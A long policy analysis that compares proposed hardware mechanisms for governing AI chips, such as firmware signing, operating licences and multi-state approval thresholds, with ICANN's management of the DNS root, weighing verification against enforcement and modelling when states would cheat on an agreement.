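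A ruleset normally applies to everyone, so it is harder to use against a single company than a licence is. A rule could still be written to affect only one company, for instance by banning a technique that nobody else uses. To protect owners, Petrie and colleagues consider a permanent *baseline ruleset*, which would allow small or harmless jobs even after a licence had expired. They compare it to a bill of rights. But an authority could not reliably force owners to install a correction, so any loophole in the baseline might stay open for the life of the chip.

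A system used only for verification would not need operating licences or compulsory updates, and nobody could use it to stop a chip. Somebody would still have to certify the design, issue identities and sign firmware, and could abuse any of these powers to hide cheating. That is a smaller danger than a remote off-switch in a rival's hands, so governments would probably find verification easier to accept as a first step.

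### What exists today

Parts of this system are already in AI chips, and manufacturers hold the keys. Chips that check their firmware at start-up run only firmware signed by the manufacturer. An AI machine may depend on several such keys because different companies make its components. Petrie and Aarne present shared approval as a change to this normal practice.

Some chips also offer *attestation*, a signed statement of a device's identity and the software it is running. Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI, includes it in a feature called Confidential Computing, which also encrypts data so that a data centre's operator cannot read them. The feature also depends on the machine's central processor, made by AMD or Intel, so anyone who relies on the attestation is trusting at least two manufacturers. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have been building on these features to produce credible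 records of how a developer trained a model.

These features were designed to protect customers' data, and they fall far short of enforcement hardware. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's early version worked within a single machine but not across the many machines of a large training job. Nvidia did not claim that this version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Attestation also doesn't stop an owner from running other software without reporting it. A regulator could conclude at most that the owner had not accounted for some of the chip's time.

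*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Counting operations on the chip still needs research and development, and Ansari cites a finding that no working prototypes existed. The flexHEG researchers do have a prototype, but it measures a chip's power consumption from outside. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

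The survey compares three ways of building a meter:

- Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for operations and data traffic, which engineers could adapt cheaply. But they were designed for finding faults and are the easiest to manipulate.
- A flexHEG enclosure would be easier to protect, but everything would depend on one guarantee processor, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
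- James Petrie, an author of both flexHEG reports, has also proposed scattering 10,000 tiny licence-checking circuits across a chip. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, but no single enclosure would protect them.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. A programme that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG devices ready for large data centres by 2027, which now looks possible only for a much weaker version, such as new firmware or seals on existing machines. More urgent proposals face the same delay. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues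 (2025) propose using limits built into chips as part of a worldwide "pause button" for dangerous training runs, but they acknowledge that the hardware in particular is not ready.

### The dispute over tracking chips

Lawmakers in Washington started with a narrower problem, the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China in violation of US export restrictions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, using false shipping papers to hide their destination.

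In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require a way of verifying the location of export-controlled chips. Exporters would also have to report chips they learned had been diverted. As introduced, the bill did not require an off-switch. Of the six powers, it relied mainly on those over device identities and location measurement.

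China reacted before Congress had passed anything. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that chips should have neither backdoors nor kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would try to take control of them.

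Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to say this, since Chinese customers would avoid a chip that Washington could turn off. Reber's argument is still good against a kill switch with a single key, but it is weaker against location checks, which can report where a chip is without giving anyone the power to stop it. China's suspicion is also easy to understand, even without evidence of a backdoor in the H20. An enforcement chip with firmware signed by an American company and licences issued in Washington would openly have the off switch that worried Beijing.

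## Which parts of the IANA arrangement could carry over?

China would probably object to an enforcement chip run by the US government, much as other governments objected to NTIA's role at the DNS root. The drafters of the IANA transition responded by dividing the powers among several organisations and giving outsiders ways to check them, rather than by moving the powers to another government. A scheme for AI hardware could borrow from their work only where its powers are similar enough to those in the IANA arrangement.

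### Matching the powers

The table compares the six powers over enforcement hardware with their nearest counterparts in the IANA arrangement. It adds a seventh, a stricter kind of operating licence described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A verifier approves each computing job in advance, and the chip runs only jobs that carry the verifier's signature. The matches are a new interpretation and do not come from the flexHEG reports.

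| Power over the hardware | Nearest IANA counterpart | How good a match |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the design and production | None | Resolver operators choose their own machines and software |
| Issuing device identities | The root's confirmation of each top-level domain's key | Partial: it covers domains, not individual machines |
| Signing firmware | PTI's use of the KSK to sign Verisign's keys | Partial: a list of keys is easy to check, but a program can hide a flaw |
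| Changing the ruleset | The Empowered Community's vote on fundamental bylaws | Partial: both need wide consent, but the bylaws bind only ICANN |
| Granting operating licences | The signatures PTI gives Verisign for each quarter | Partial: they also expire, but only Verisign needs them |
| Revoking | Revoking an old root key | Weak: PTI cannot switch off anyone's computer |
| Approving each job | None | PTI has no say over what people do with their domain names |

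Both gaps are serious. A hidden flaw in the chip's design could defeat every other control, and running the DNS root provides no experience in preventing one. ICANN also has not had to judge what people do with their computers. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate services that use domain names, or the content of those services, beyond its narrow mission.

### Separating policy, operation and custody

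Having separate bodies make decisions, prepare the firmware and hold the keys is the easiest feature to carry over. If one body did all three, it could exempt a friend from the rules on its own. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority, and suggests that this could be a group of stakeholder representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent. The choice matters because a regulator would both decide and sign, whereas an escrow agent would sign only on other people's instructions.

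A custodian also needs to know what it is signing. *Governable AI* (2025) describes an official who plugs a USB key into a terminal to sign new rules. The terminal computes a short fingerprint of the rules and sends only that fingerprint to a chip in the USB key, which signs it. A hacked terminal could therefore display one ruleset and submit the fingerprint of another. PTI and Verisign guard against a similar swap by comparing fingerprints over a separate channel. Officials who sign AI rules could compute the fingerprint on their own equipment and then compare it in the same way.

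The IANA version of this separation is too weak to copy exactly. ICANN supervises PTI, its own subsidiary, and a single country's courts can give orders to ICANN, PTI and Verisign. For AI hardware, the rule-makers, the firmware developer and the licensing office should be independent of each other and based in different countries, so that no single government could compel all three to cooperate in an abuse. But each government could still stop the part of the work done on its territory.

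### Shared custody and public ceremonies

Ceremonies address the danger that someone will use a key in secret. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can prove a party signed an update by showing the party's signature on it. Proving that the party did *not* sign some other update is much harder, and would probably take evidence from every device that contains its private key. PTI's ceremonies provide something close to that evidence, because the KSK stays in a few known modules and outsiders watch PTI use it.

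The same method would suit a key that all countries rely on, such as the top key for device identities. Volunteers from rival countries could each control a card, as the Crypto Officers do. Since nobody can hold a ceremony for every chip, the top key would sign a few lesser keys, which factories would use to certify individual devices.

FlexHEG devices might need new firmware every three months, which matches the schedule of the root's key ceremonies. But a serious security hole could not wait for the next ceremony, so some of the volunteers would have to be on call between ceremonies.

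States are also unlikely to allow cameras near the keys they use to approve rules. Outsiders could check the results instead. Gomes proposes a tamper-evident log of every licence, attestation and enforcement action, open to independent auditors.

Witnesses could also help with production, where the root has no precedent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want representatives of each major bloc inside the factories. (The same two researchers wrote the technical flexHEG report.) They also suggest production machines that need an international official's authorisation before they can make a different chip. Inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, very thoroughly. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, the chance that at least one would end up in the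 sample is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If 100 devices are compromised, the chance that sampling detects any of them is only about 10%. A state that wanted to train a large model in secret would need many compromised devices, so sampling is a useful deterrent against secret training. It offers little protection against the theft of a finished model, which might take only one compromised device.

### Service levels and a customer committee

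A delay at PTI makes a domain manager wait longer for a new name server, but a delay in renewing a licence would stop the customer's chips from working. The licensing office would therefore need strict targets for how fast it renews licences, how often it refuses one by mistake and how long it takes to register a new device.

A committee of data-centre operators could check the licensing office's figures every month, as the Customer Standing Committee does for PTI. In the bylaws text it circulated in May, ICANN (2026) asks for committee members with direct experience of the naming function, and data-centre operators would know the licensing office's work equally well.

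The licensing office's customers, however, would also be the companies it restrains. Registries want PTI to be fast and accurate and gain little if it is careless, but a company that hopes to exceed a training limit would welcome a careless office. The office's customer committee should therefore judge its speed and errors but have no say in how strict the rules are.

Monthly averages can also hide unfair treatment. The office could publish its refusals by country to let each state see whether its companies were doing worse than others. Customers need protection from the office's delays too. Gomes suggests that a device that misses a compliance check should lose some capabilities rather than shut down at once.

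### Replacing the operator

An operator that cannot be replaced has little reason to respond to complaints. A new operator of the DNS root would need a key that resolvers already trust, and PTI took 21 months to introduce its latest one. FlexHEG devices could adapt faster because Petrie and Aarne would let an update change the list of parties whose signatures a device accepts. The existing signers could vote in a new operator, and every device would recognise it after the next update.

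The same feature could let some signers expel a rival or take over the system. ICANN guards against this kind of takeover with its fundamental bylaws, which, according to a draft guide by ICANN (2025), cover its mission, the selection of directors, the accountability mechanisms and the procedure for amending the bylaws. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar scale of thresholds for hardware, in which a small majority could adjust a number within a fixed range but an update to the whole system would need a supermajority. Changing the list of signers should require the highest threshold. PTI's practice statement is a poor model because a committee of insiders can amend its three-of-seven rule.

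Two more changes would make the threat of replacement credible. Manufacturers could install a standby operator's key in every device from the start, in case the current operator refused to sign its own replacement. Customers would also need a choice of equipment. Gomes proposes an open standard for the interface through which devices prove their compliance, while allowing manufacturers to patent the technology behind it. ICANN's replacement procedure is a poor model because it could take years and gives the board two votes on whether to replace its own affiliate.

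### Outside arbitration

A company that loses its licence through malice or error needs someone outside the licensing office to hear its case. The Independent Review Process (IRP) is meant to take six months, twice the length of a three-month licence. The first .web case took 30 months, and a company without working chips could go bankrupt before winning a case that long.

An arbitration panel for AI hardware would therefore need the power, which IRP panels lack, to keep a company's chips running during the case. If the office refused to sign a temporary licence, the panel would sign one with its own key. That key could also be stolen or misused, so it should permit only work that the company's previous licence had allowed.

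The disputes would also be harder to judge than ICANN's. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, describes ICANN's disputes as an "exceptionally narrow and easily defined category". The .web panel could reach its findings by comparing ICANN's conduct with ICANN's own rules. Judging whether a training run is too dangerous could depend on trade secrets, classified intelligence and unsettled science. Arbitrators could still decide whether the office had followed its published criteria or counted a company's operations correctly, which would cover many ordinary complaints.

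States would probably not accept arbitration in disputes with one another. Even the IRP excludes disputes over who should run a country's domain, and no higher court could make a state comply if it lost a case over its chips.

### How approvers would change the rules

These five features could keep the people who run the system honest, but they do not settle who makes its rules. An appendix to Aarne and Petrie's report proposes a simple arrangement:

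- *Consent.* Every approver must sign a change to the ruleset. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would install their public keys when it assembles the device.
- *Expiry.* Each update has a limited lifetime, for example three months. If the owner has not installed a newer one by then, the device locks.
- *Extension.* A fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current update.

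Unanimous consent prevents a group of states from turning the rules against another. It also lets the approver most tolerant of risk limit how strict the rules can be, because that approver won't sign anything stricter. Adding approvers makes this worse and slows every decision. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that smaller states share a single approver's position.

If firmware versions did not expire, owners could ignore an update they disliked. Governments might instead ask owners to prove which version they were running and retaliate against anyone who fell behind. But if a device can return to an earlier version, its owner can install the new rules, prove they are installed and then switch back. If it cannot, a state can still delay installing the new rules until everyone else is bound by them, and for a while it alone can break them. Aarne and Petrie would have the first versions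 expire after perhaps a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly, and would lengthen that period as the firmware became more reliable.

Extending the current update prevents a disagreement among approvers from shutting down the chips. Otherwise, an approver could demand concessions by refusing to sign a new update before the current one expired. This threat would be most serious from a state that had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running without updates.

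### Five approvers and a deadline

Suppose five approvers have a ruleset that allows at most 10²⁶ operations per model and expires on 31 March. After an accident in February, four of them want to lower the limit to 10²⁵. The fifth refuses to sign, so the limit stays at 10²⁶.

The old ruleset will still expire on 31 March unless enough approvers extend it. If an extension takes three signatures, any three approvers can refuse and stop every device, including those of the two that wanted to continue. The four that want a lower limit could use this threat against the fifth. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome using this leverage to force others to accept more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits, but three approvers could also refuse to sign for a much worse reason.

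If an extension needs only one signature, all five approvers would have to refuse before the devices stopped. Suppose the fifth approver gives in and signs the lower limit with the others, but then secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset for a data centre that never installed the new one. The devices there accept the extension because they cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. The fifth approver can keep training models with ten times as many operations as its rivals.

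If an extension requires *k* of the five signatures, *k* approvers can keep the old rules in force, and 6 − *k* can stop every device by refusing to sign. A higher threshold makes secret extensions harder and shutdowns easier, and no threshold prevents both. With five approvers, three is a reasonable compromise. With three approvers, a majority is two, and any two could together make demands of the third.

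Aarne and Petrie consider other defences against a secret extension. Devices could prove which version they are running, but a state might move some chips to a hidden data centre and claim they were lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers every signature and refuses to sign two conflicting updates or extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

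A public log would also help. Devices could require proof that an extension had been logged before accepting it, so that other approvers would find out about it. This would carry over one of the root's best protections, that anyone can read the published zone. But whoever ran the log could block an extension by refusing to record it.

### Why deadlock is safer at ICANN

The table compares the five-approver example with the thresholds for ICANN's fundamental bylaws and for the root key.

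| Decision | Needed to act | Enough to block | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the flexHEG ruleset | 5 of 5 | 1 | The current ruleset runs towards its expiry |
| Extend the flexHEG ruleset | 3 of 5 | 3 | Every device locks |
| Amend a fundamental bylaw | 3 of 5, with at most 1 against | 2 objections, or 3 groups that don't approve | The old bylaw stays in force |
| Activate the root key at one site | 3 of 7 officers | 5 | The existing signatures eventually run out |

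If a vote in the Empowered Community fails, ICANN keeps its old bylaws for as long as necessary, so the participants can tolerate high thresholds and slow procedures. FlexHEG's approvers, however, would have to reach a new agreement, or at least extend the old one, every few months.

The 2026 amendments show how long even an uncontroversial change can take. ICANN's board approved them on 3 May, and the country-code council consented on 19 June (ccNSO Council, *Approval Action Decision*, 2026). The generic-domain council's letter came on 2 July (GNSO Council, 2026), the last day of the decision period (NRO, *Follow-up Notice to the ASO Community on the Approval Action Decision Period*, 2026). This two-month process would fit within a three-month lifetime but not the one-month lifetime proposed for early firmware. The amendments also passed without the governments' committee, whereas under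 flexHEG's unanimity rule one silent approver would have stopped them.

The root key resembles a flexHEG extension more closely, because the root also stops working properly if people refuse to sign for long enough. But the Crypto Officers just activate a key together, whereas each approver's signature is a vote. PTI can also use its other site or replace an absent officer, but nobody could replace a state that refused to sign, because its public key would be in every device and it could veto any update that removed it.

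For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite threshold. A signature from any one of several major states would be enough, so an owner's chips could be disabled only if all of them refused to sign. This makes sense where wrongly refusing a licence would do more harm than wrongly granting one, but it would be a bad rule for licences to train the most dangerous models, since a company would need only one friendly government to sign.

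### Other ways out of a deadlock

*Supermajority voting* would prevent any single state from blocking changes. If four of five approvers were enough, the four in the example could lower the limit at once. But they could also slow down a type of chip used mainly by the fifth, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change alone. They put that number at *n* − *k* for a threshold of *k* out of *n* votes, but blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1. If every major state had a blocking share, the system would work much like one with approvers. States might accept a real supermajority only if none could predict which of them would be outvoted.

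With a *baseline ruleset*, a device would fall back to its permanently allowed jobs at expiry instead of locking. Hospitals could keep using existing AI models while governments argued about new ones, and a separate extension rule might become unnecessary. Approvers could even see their veto as desirable if it stopped only research on new models. This is the most promising alternative because it makes deadlock less destructive, as deadlock already is at ICANN. But early devices may not be able to support it, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from advanced AI research.

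Under a *ratchet*, rules could only become looser. The simplest version would make updates voluntary, so owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. A ratchet might suit a world where governments had banned nearly all large computing jobs after a serious AI accident and were then allowing them one type at a time. But it would rule out the change that the four approvers wanted in February. Governments also could not force owners to repair a security flaw, nor could they tighten the rules if better algorithms made small computations dangerous.

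### States or stakeholders?

NTIA refused to hand its role to any government-led or intergovernmental body, whereas Aarne and Petrie expect governments to have the final say. Each position makes sense for its system. The US government wanted to keep governments from using the root to control speech, and the root could work without their formal consent. Enforcement hardware would limit what companies and perhaps armies could do. A state with its own chip factories could leave the agreement by making chips without the safeguards, and a board of engineers and user groups could do little to stop it. Any worldwide regime would therefore need the consent of the states that could undermine it.

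Requiring states to agree unanimously protects them only from each other. All five approvers might still accept a rule that made AI systems report political dissidents. Aarne and Petrie recommend that states write protections into their own laws or constitutions, though these would be weakest in the countries where people most needed them. They also recommend confining the system to specialised AI chips and, if possible, adding a baseline ruleset.

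People outside government could make such abuses harder. Independent engineers could look for hidden flaws in the design, and data-centre companies could warn that a proposed rule would interrupt ordinary work. Civil society groups could object when governments agreed too readily. Gomes would give these groups formal seats in the oversight system, access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions before independent reviewers. Rules would also lapse unless the authorities renewed them. Gomes proposes that smaller countries pool the technical experts needed to check compliance through consortia modelled on the regional internet registries.

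States would probably refuse to give any of these groups a veto over rules that affect national security. They would also resist opening the records of military data centres or letting a review body cancel their signatures. They might be more willing to share power with large companies. Aarne and Petrie think a major multinational could have enough leverage to negotiate its own vote, which would let a company that uses huge numbers of chips help set its own limits.

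Reserving seats for independent experts would not fully solve this problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) invites people to take part as individuals, but *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) reports complaints that companies have captured it by employing many of those individuals. Anyone who takes a non-state seat should at least have to disclose who pays them.

States might more easily accept non-state groups having rights to obtain information and delay rules. At ICANN, each Decisional Participant can demand to inspect certain records on its own, although nobody had publicly used this power when Domain Incite's *Community revolts over ICANN's auction proceeds power grab* appeared. Non-state groups could have a similar right to inspect the hardware system's logs, and could also be able to force a public hearing before a rule took effect, except in an emergency. Each group should be able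 to use these rights alone, because ALAC's petitions at ICANN lapsed before any hearing when no other group supported them.

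## Where does the comparison fail?

Anyone who runs a DNS resolver can stop following ICANN's root at any time, but chip owners could not leave an AI hardware regime. A right to inspect logs or force a hearing would therefore matter more in that regime than it does at ICANN.

### Users who can leave

Leaving ICANN's root is technically easy. OpenNIC, an alternative root run by its users, includes all of ICANN's top-level domains and adds some of its own. Until it closed in 2019, the Open Root Server Network normally kept its copy of the root synchronized with ICANN's. The operators of such a copy can restore an entry they think ICANN removed dishonestly, and anyone who runs a resolver that checks signatures can install a different trust anchor. Few people leave, because ICANN's root reaches everybody and they seldom have a reason to.

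The possibility has still influenced decisions. The American court that protected Iran's .ir domain feared that a forced transfer would lead other countries to set up a rival root. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Revitalising Global Internet Governance*, when Ukraine asked for action against Russia in 2022, ICANN and RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, prioritized their duty to keep the internet from splintering. PTI also postponed its first key change because it could not make resolvers adopt the new key.

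Resolver operators can switch to a different root, which protects users in a way that no bylaw does. An operator in Brazil needs no petition or legal standing to switch, and ICANN's board cannot amend that option away. The Empowered Community, by contrast, can act only through five recognised groups, on listed subjects and within short deadlines. But an operator that leaves alone mainly inconveniences its own users, so many would leave together only over a grave abuse, such as deleting a country's domain, and not over the price of .com.

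Al Ramiah and colleagues want to make dangerous training runs "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible". Hardware that enforces this has to deny its owner the option of installing another trust anchor, or it would restrain nobody. If the approvers agreed on an abusive rule, the owner would have only formal remedies, and ICANN's formal remedies have a poor record.

An agreement can let states leave openly, however, as long as it stops them from leaving secretly. Aarne and Petrie point out that when a device only verifies, the user always knows what it is verifying and can refuse. Everyone else can then treat the refusal as a warning. Devices that enforce a ruleset give owners less freedom to leave. A baseline ruleset would let them keep running small jobs whatever the approvers decided, perhaps on clusters no larger than malicious users could build from consumer chips.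 A ratchet would let them keep their old rules. Neither would let them take a large job to another authority, the way a resolver operator can switch to another root. This is a good reason to try verification before enforcement.

### Rivals who gain by cheating

Nobody gains much by breaking away from the DNS root. A country with its own root would either lose access to domain names elsewhere or have to copy most of ICANN's list. By contrast, a state that secretly trained a stronger AI model than an agreement allowed might gain a lasting military or economic lead.

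Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to work out when such an agreement would hold. Each state can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. If the other finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and both race without limits. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Neither state gains by cheating as long as

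U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The terms are:

- *U(W)*, the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement;
- *P(doom)*, the probability that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides;
- *P(W|D)*, the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement.

The left side is what a cheater can expect on average, since it receives U(W) only if the race avoids catastrophe and it also wins. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and the first to cheat has a 70% chance of winning. Then

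1.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.945,

which is slightly less than 1, so both states do better by keeping the agreement. If winning is worth 2 and nothing else changes, the result is

2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26,

and cheating pays. The agreement would then hold only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 29%.

Aarne and Petrie base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the risk would presumably be higher if states did not coordinate. The value of 1.5 for U(W) is more doubtful. A state that wanted only to keep what it had would put U(W) near 1, while a state that valued each additional resource equally would put it between 2 and 10, depending on its present share. For two equal blocs that valued resources equally in this way, U(W) would be 2. With a 10% risk, the agreement would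 then hold only if the first bloc to cheat had less than a 56% chance of winning, so the other would have to detect the cheating almost immediately.

If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile, even for a state that is certain to win the race. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold for this risk as 1/U(W), but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 4, the printed formula gives 25% and the correct one gives 75%, so anyone who relied on the printed formula could think an unsafe agreement was safe.

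The model has other simplifications. It has only two players, who share the same values. Each of them either wins or loses outright, and a single detected violation ends the agreement. Aarne and Petrie also concede that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, although the model gives both outcomes a value of 0. Correcting this would be enough to reverse the first example. If losing to a rival is worth 0.25, the cheater can expect

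0.9 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 1.0125,

and the agreement fails. Aarne and Petrie think their basic conclusions would survive more realistic assumptions. They are probably right that quick detection and a widely recognised danger make agreements more stable, but the example passes by too small a margin to show that a real agreement would hold.

The same calculation applies to joining the agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still sign, given plausible values. But with their own values of 1.5 for winning and 10% for the risk of catastrophe, the state would not sign, because racing is worth 1.08 and the agreement is worth 1. It would sign only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 17%, or if the weaker state offered concessions that made the agreement worth more to it.

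Hardware design can help by limiting the cheater's lead. Under a verification agreement, the other state can respond as soon as it detects a violation, since its own chips have no locks to remove, so the cheater's chance of winning stays close to even. Under an enforced ruleset, a state that found a way round the locks could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. One danger of verification is that both sides have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready if the agreement collapses. Verification would also fail if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, though Aarne and Petrie did not find that particularly plausible in April 2025.

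ICANN's institutions offer little help with any of this because they restrain the people who run the root and have never had to find users who were secretly breaking its rules. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to detect secret violations involving AI, as they already do with nuclear weapons.

### Mistakes that nobody can take back

A wrong entry for .se is visible to everyone, and the damage ends within about two days of a correction. If approvers wrongly allow a company to train a dangerous model, they can revoke its licence, but once the model has been trained, anyone with a copy can run it on other machines. Governments would also want to keep some approvals secret, so outsiders might never learn of the mistake.

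Open models show how hard it is to recall a copy. Mark Datysgeld, who took part in the CircleID debate on internet and AI governance in February 2026, pointed out that people around the world already have such models on their hard drives. Many of them can run on a consumer graphics card.

The hardware could delay the point of no return. A device used for research could send an advanced model only to devices that proved they were running suitable firmware. As long as the model stayed within the system, its approvers could withdraw permission to use it. But an attacker might need to compromise only one device to steal the model, and the approvers' signatures could not then restore control over it.

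Since the IANA transition, outsiders have checked root changes only after they are made, so the transition is a poor guide on this point. An AI regime would need an independent check before it approves its most dangerous jobs, and that check would have to be more thorough than NTIA's was. Wrongly refusing a job does less lasting harm than wrongly approving one, since the company can run a refused job later.

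### Procedures that take years

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years. At that rate, it would grow more than fortyfold in 30 months, the length of the first .web case. Engineers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a limit could become too loose while a panel was still deciding whether someone had broken it.

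This objection applies more to ICANN's constitution than to its daily work, since replacing a name server doesn't require amending a bylaw. An AI regime could also keep slow procedures for its basic rules and let a smaller body adjust numerical thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update computing thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

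They suggest a panel of experts could use tests of AI systems to decide when to change a threshold. For example, if a new model matched the best earlier one with a tenth of the computing power, the panel could lower the threshold. They do not want to use the tests as the main safeguard, because a test can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

A panel that could act quickly would have much of the power that the slow procedures were meant to restrain. ICANN's operators can work fast partly because PTI decides little when it processes a routine request. A panel that lowered a limit could stop a project worth billions, and its members would face far more pressure than PTI's staff. A fixed range of limits, like the one Petrie and Aarne suggest, would restrain the panel. But if AI advanced faster than the negotiators expected, the right limit could fall outside that range.

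### A technology without a root

In July 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named ICANN as "another potential model" for governing AI, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). He had previously suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In early 2026 Chris McElroy, who had served in several internet governance working groups, revived the comparison in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* with a list of questions, including whether AI would be harder or easier to govern because it has no root.

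Charles Mok, the Internet Society trustee, considered ICANN as a model in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* and later summed up his view as "no". He argues that ICANN grew out of unusually favourable conditions. The US government wanted to "spin off" the work, and engineers had been debating how to run it since the 1980s. Domain names also have to be unique, so registries can charge for them. Those charges give ICANN a regular income, part of which pays for open participation.

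Mok's most important point is that the founders of internet governance hoped for "one world, one Internet", but hardly anyone wants "one world, one AI". Most governments would like more AI systems to choose from, and many want their own to protect their languages and independence. He adds that governments and large companies already dominate AI policy, leaving little room for civil society.

Sophia Bekele, the founder of DotConnectAfrica, and Mok agree that ICANN's narrow mandate makes it an unsuitable model. Bekele wants the Global South to help design a new institution that can examine misconduct at every level. She attacked Mok for holding up ICANN as a model, which he had not done. In a comment under CircleID's article, she defended her reading by quoting a July 2024 LinkedIn post by Mok, but the quotation's first sentence matches the words that Axios attributed to Altman.

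Datysgeld objected to the comparison on technical grounds. He wrote that one group could capture the DNS root because everyone needs the same one, whereas people who dislike the policy behind an open AI model can copy the model, retrain it and run it themselves. He thought the supply of computing power might become a similar chokepoint but doubted that any chokepoint would be impossible to get around.

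In a mailing-list discussion that began with Crépin-Leblond (2026), in *FW*, the Mexican professor Alejandro Pisanty objected that AI has no central point of control "(not yet at least!)". Enforcement hardware would create one. His objection therefore defeats the idea of an ICANN for AI as a whole, but it does not settle who should hold the keys if governments decide to build locks into the chips.

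Other participants in internet governance are more hopeful. Another CircleID post argues that AI governance can build on existing principles such as openness, inclusion and transparency. Mok would accept much of that, but these principles do not determine who should sign a chip's firmware. According to Georgia Tech, Milton Mueller thinks ICANN shows that non-state bodies can run critical infrastructure responsibly, and he warns that states tend to turn technology into weapons or tools of surveillance. He also told Hendrix that states are too "militaristic and nationalistic" to create global governance together. If he is right, governments will struggle to agree on rules for AI chips, but a non-state body would still have no way to make those governments obey.

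### Two roots in one chip

Even the chips may not need a single root. For countries that cannot agree on one trusted design, Aarne and Petrie suggest a device with two guarantee processors, one designed and made by each of two rival blocs, that would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other.

Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors. They could solve this by putting one enclosure inside another, with each bloc making one. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could tolerate the extra expense if, for example, it raised security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

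The Internet Architecture Board's case against two DNS roots does not apply to this design, because the two processors have to agree before the chip does anything. The blocs share no key, but their processors act like a two-of-two threshold, so either bloc can stop the chip on its own. A bloc that hid a shutdown command in its processor could disable its rival's chips by making the outputs differ. Each extra bloc with its own processor could do the same, so the design suits a world with only two blocs.

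Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips. Each bloc would want to make the enclosures strong, because they would restrain its rival. They reject this for the guarantee processor, since a deliberate flaw in the licence system could let the bloc that built it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

Countries outside both blocs could trust the two-processor device as long as the blocs did not conspire against them. But they would have no key of their own, so two governments would be supervising them instead of one. Each bloc would also have to decide who signed the firmware for its own processor. ICANN's division of powers could help allies make that decision, even if rivals never shared a root.

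### Could the handover happen again?

One country could instead hold the keys at first and transfer them later, as the United States did with the IANA functions. Four conditions made the 2016 handover possible, and most of them are missing for AI chips.

The US government was willing to give up its stewardship of IANA, but it took 18 years to do so because it valued its influence and doubted ICANN's abilities, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Stakeholder Perspectives on the IANA Transition*. There is little sign of similar willingness over AI. Bekele reports that the American delegation rejected "global governance of AI" at a summit in India in February 2026. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to release its next models first to partners approved by the government.

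By 2016 ICANN was an experienced operator, with 18 years of practice and a record showing it could do the work. Nobody has run a licensing office for AI chips or managed a ruleset that rival states share. Chip manufacturers know how to sign firmware, but they would be regulating their own customers and have to obey their home governments. A new operator could gain experience by running a verification system for several years before receiving any power to stop a chip.

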